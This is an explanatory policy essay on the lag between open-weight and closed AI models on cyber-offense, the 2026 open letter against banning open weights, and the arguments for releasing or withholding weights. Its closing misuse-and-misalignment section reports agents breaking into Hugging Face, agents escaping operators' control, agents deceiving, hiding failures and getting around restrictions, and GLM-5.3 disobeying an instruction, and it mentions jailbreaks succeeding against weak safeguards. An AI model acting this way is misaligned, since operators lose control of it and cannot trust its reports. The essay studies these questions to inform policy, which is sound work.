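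In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on hacking alone, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. In the second, models had to attack simulated company networks. One attack involved 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

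AISI trusts the network results less because it tested on only a few networks, with no one defending them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Two later estimates concern GLM-5.3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the model about four months behind leading American systems on hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag for it.

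| Published | Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

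A lag of four to seven months fits all of these estimates. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. It has narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, where it was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch's average lag for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

Results that developers report themselves can show no lag. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The independent estimates are more reliable because Z.ai chose which results to publish. But all of the estimates measure the lag from release dates, so they leave out closed models that developers are using internally but have not yet released.

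### What a few months are worth

The short lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a closed developer can keep a particular ability from attackers. If Anthropic blocks its customers from using a new hacking ability, and an open-weight model has the same ability six months later, the block has delayed attackers by about six months. By then the closed developer has stronger models that attackers can't freely use, so at any given time its restrictions keep roughly the latest six months of progress from people who rely on open weights.

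Defenders can use the same months to find flaws in their software with the strongest closed models and fix them before attackers have comparable tools. AISI says that this period is short and that organisations should improve their basic security now.

The usefulness of the window depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company may write a fix in a day, but its users are safe only after they install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Finding a flaw early doesn't help much if attackers can locate it from the published fix before users are protected.

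A few months to prepare would help far less against a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

The lag also delays defenders who don't get early access to closed models. A small hospital that wasn't among Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview had to wait for an ordinary release or for an open-weight model to catch up, and by then attackers could use the open-weight model too.

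### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered responses such as sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models the year before.

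On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter against prohibiting open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The letter had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI. The full text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

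The signatories accept that open weights carry risks, but argue that they also make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also think open weights can improve safety, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find flaws that the developer of a closed model misses.

Amodei replied in a post on the Anthropic website on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. Openness doesn't affect that risk, since such a government could train its model in secret. He proposed limiting China's access to advanced chips, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring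 safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both would use targeted laws against unlawful distillation. Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question.

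Nearly everyone involved has money at stake. *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), from the news site State of AI, points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft sells access to closed models while also hosting open ones. It adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all benefit if Washington restricted foreign open-weight competitors. OpenAI and Google signed the letter anyway, though they also publish open-weight models. Amazon signed even though it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to the same article, but it also rents out the computers people use to run open models. Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation would hold back some of its competitors. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, mentions Anthropic's planned stock market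 listing as another reason to read its claims about competitors carefully.

OpenAI signed the letter but still worried about particular models. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

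### The case for publishing

The letter's argument about defence depends on three premises, all of which concern misuse by people:

- Attackers will get capable AI whatever American developers do.
- Many defenders can't rely on closed models.
- When both sides have the same tools, defenders gain at least as much as attackers.

The first premise is true of abilities that open-weight models already have. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, so restricting an American model of the same strength would achieve little. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that limits on American developers could keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. But the premise is much weaker for a model that is ahead of every other open-weight model, because releasing it would give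 attackers its abilities months before they could get them elsewhere.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after closed ones blocked its investigation of the July attack. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access for defensive security research, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Closed developers could weaken this premise by giving more researchers access, though researchers would still need a company's permission to study its product.

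The third premise is the least certain. Mythos Preview helped defenders find thousands of flaws, but Anthropic had kept attackers from using the same model, so this is evidence that a head start helps defenders, not that equal access does. Attacks can also be cheap. Anthropic's testers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40. Equal access might still favour defenders of software that updates itself within days, but it probably favours attackers where defence takes years, as in biology.

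Another argument for publishing applies no matter who gains more from equal tools. The signatories warn that keeping advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure, and Stoica questions leaving the most powerful systems to a handful of companies. This is also a concern about misuse, by the companies or by a government that controls them. Stoica also has an interest here, since he co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter.

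Open weights reduce that concentration. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. If a closed service raises its prices or withdraws a model, its customers can switch to an open-weight one. Open weights do less to reduce concentration among the most capable models, where closed developers remain several months ahead. Few people own the hardware needed to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. Someone could also support open weights to promote competition while wanting developers to hold back the few models most useful for attacks.

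### The case for withholding the most capable models

The argument against releasing weights is about particular models, so it has to begin with marginal risk. It holds only if the release gives attackers much more than they already had, closed safeguards would have stopped a good share of the misuse, nobody else was about to publish an equivalent model, and delaying attackers is worth more than the benefits lost by keeping the model closed.

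Early tests of Kimi K3 were reassuring about the first premise. In July, the American and British institutes gave it 41 tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 soon did much better than Kimi K3, with 50 complete attacks on the same benchmark.

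The security company Irregular found a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models. It reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test. These results suggest that GLM-5.3 was an advance for people limited to open weights but still much weaker than the best closed model. They come from controlled tests, which show what attackers could do with the model but don't measure how much harm attackers have done with it.

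The best evidence for the second premise is that simple attacks that usually worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. Skilled groups can still jailbreak closed models, but safeguards can reduce total misuse without stopping everyone. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 significantly increase what malicious people can do, though they accept that the model can also help defenders.

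The third premise is harder to test, because nobody knows what other developers would have published if Z.ai had kept its weights private. Kimi K3's results suggest that the next-best open-weight model was well behind on attacks of this kind, so Z.ai probably made the ability openly available sooner. But a competitor might have caught up within months, so an agreement among several developers to wait would achieve more than restraint by a single developer.

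Nobody has measured whether the benefits of such a delay outweigh its drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report* weighs the benefits of open weights for research and for people with fewer resources against the loss of control after release, but it doesn't settle this question.

### Proposals between a ban and free release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting models into tiers by capability. Developers could freely publish models for teaching. Researchers and businesses might have to register to use stronger models, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, whose weights would stay private. Regulators would assign each model to a tier, using evidence that includes whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The scheme would preserve most of the benefits of openness, but a single country could undermine it by allowing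 its developers to publish top-tier weights.

Amodei's plan for mandatory testing has the same weakness, and he says it would need China's participation. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

Governments had mostly avoided restricting open weights. Toh and Jain write that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if they grew. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that a new White House AI framework left out open-weight models.

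### Misuse and misalignment

Most of the premises in this dispute concern misuse, in which a person gets a model to do something harmful. Openness has a different effect on misalignment, in which a model acts against its operator's intentions.

When an operator tries to misuse a closed model, the developer can intervene. Misalignment is different because the threat comes from the model, and the operator is the first party in a position to guard against it. A company that runs an open-weight model usually wants to know if the model is deceiving it, and it can read the model's raw reasoning and internal states. Controlling the weights doesn't protect a closed developer from its own model. OpenAI was operating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they were running on its own systems.

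antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, argues from that incident that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's risks, because the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while it is testing a new model. He is probably right about where a new kind of failure would appear first, since the most capable models are closed and laboratories run them before anyone else. It doesn't follow that the risk stays there. If open-weight models reach the same abilities four to seven months later, many more operators will be running them, and most will have less money and expertise for monitoring than OpenAI.

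If closed developers publish what goes wrong with their models, the lag between closed and open-weight models could give open-weight developers time to test for the same failures before release. Such testing matters more for open weights because a misaligned model will stay in use wherever its operators don't replace it.

Amodei's argument against a ban overlooks this distinction. He groups misuse with alignment problems and says that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about either, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. That is a good reason to think a ban wouldn't prevent misuse. But a misaligned model could harm an honest company that runs it, so a ban might reduce that risk, although testing the model first would be much less drastic.

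There is little evidence on whether open-weight models are more or less misaligned than closed ones. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. This may only be because the Chinese models were less capable or their operators were watching less closely.

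Outside researchers can at least test open-weight models without asking the developer. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. Tests that only check whether the answer is correct would miss this. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same weights and see whether the behaviour changes when they alter the model's settings.

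Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. His employer's business depends on open models, but his point applies equally to closed ones. An operator can deny an agent access to the internet or customer records regardless of who holds the weights. This protects against a misaligned model as long as the isolation holds, but not against misuse by an operator who wants to do harm.
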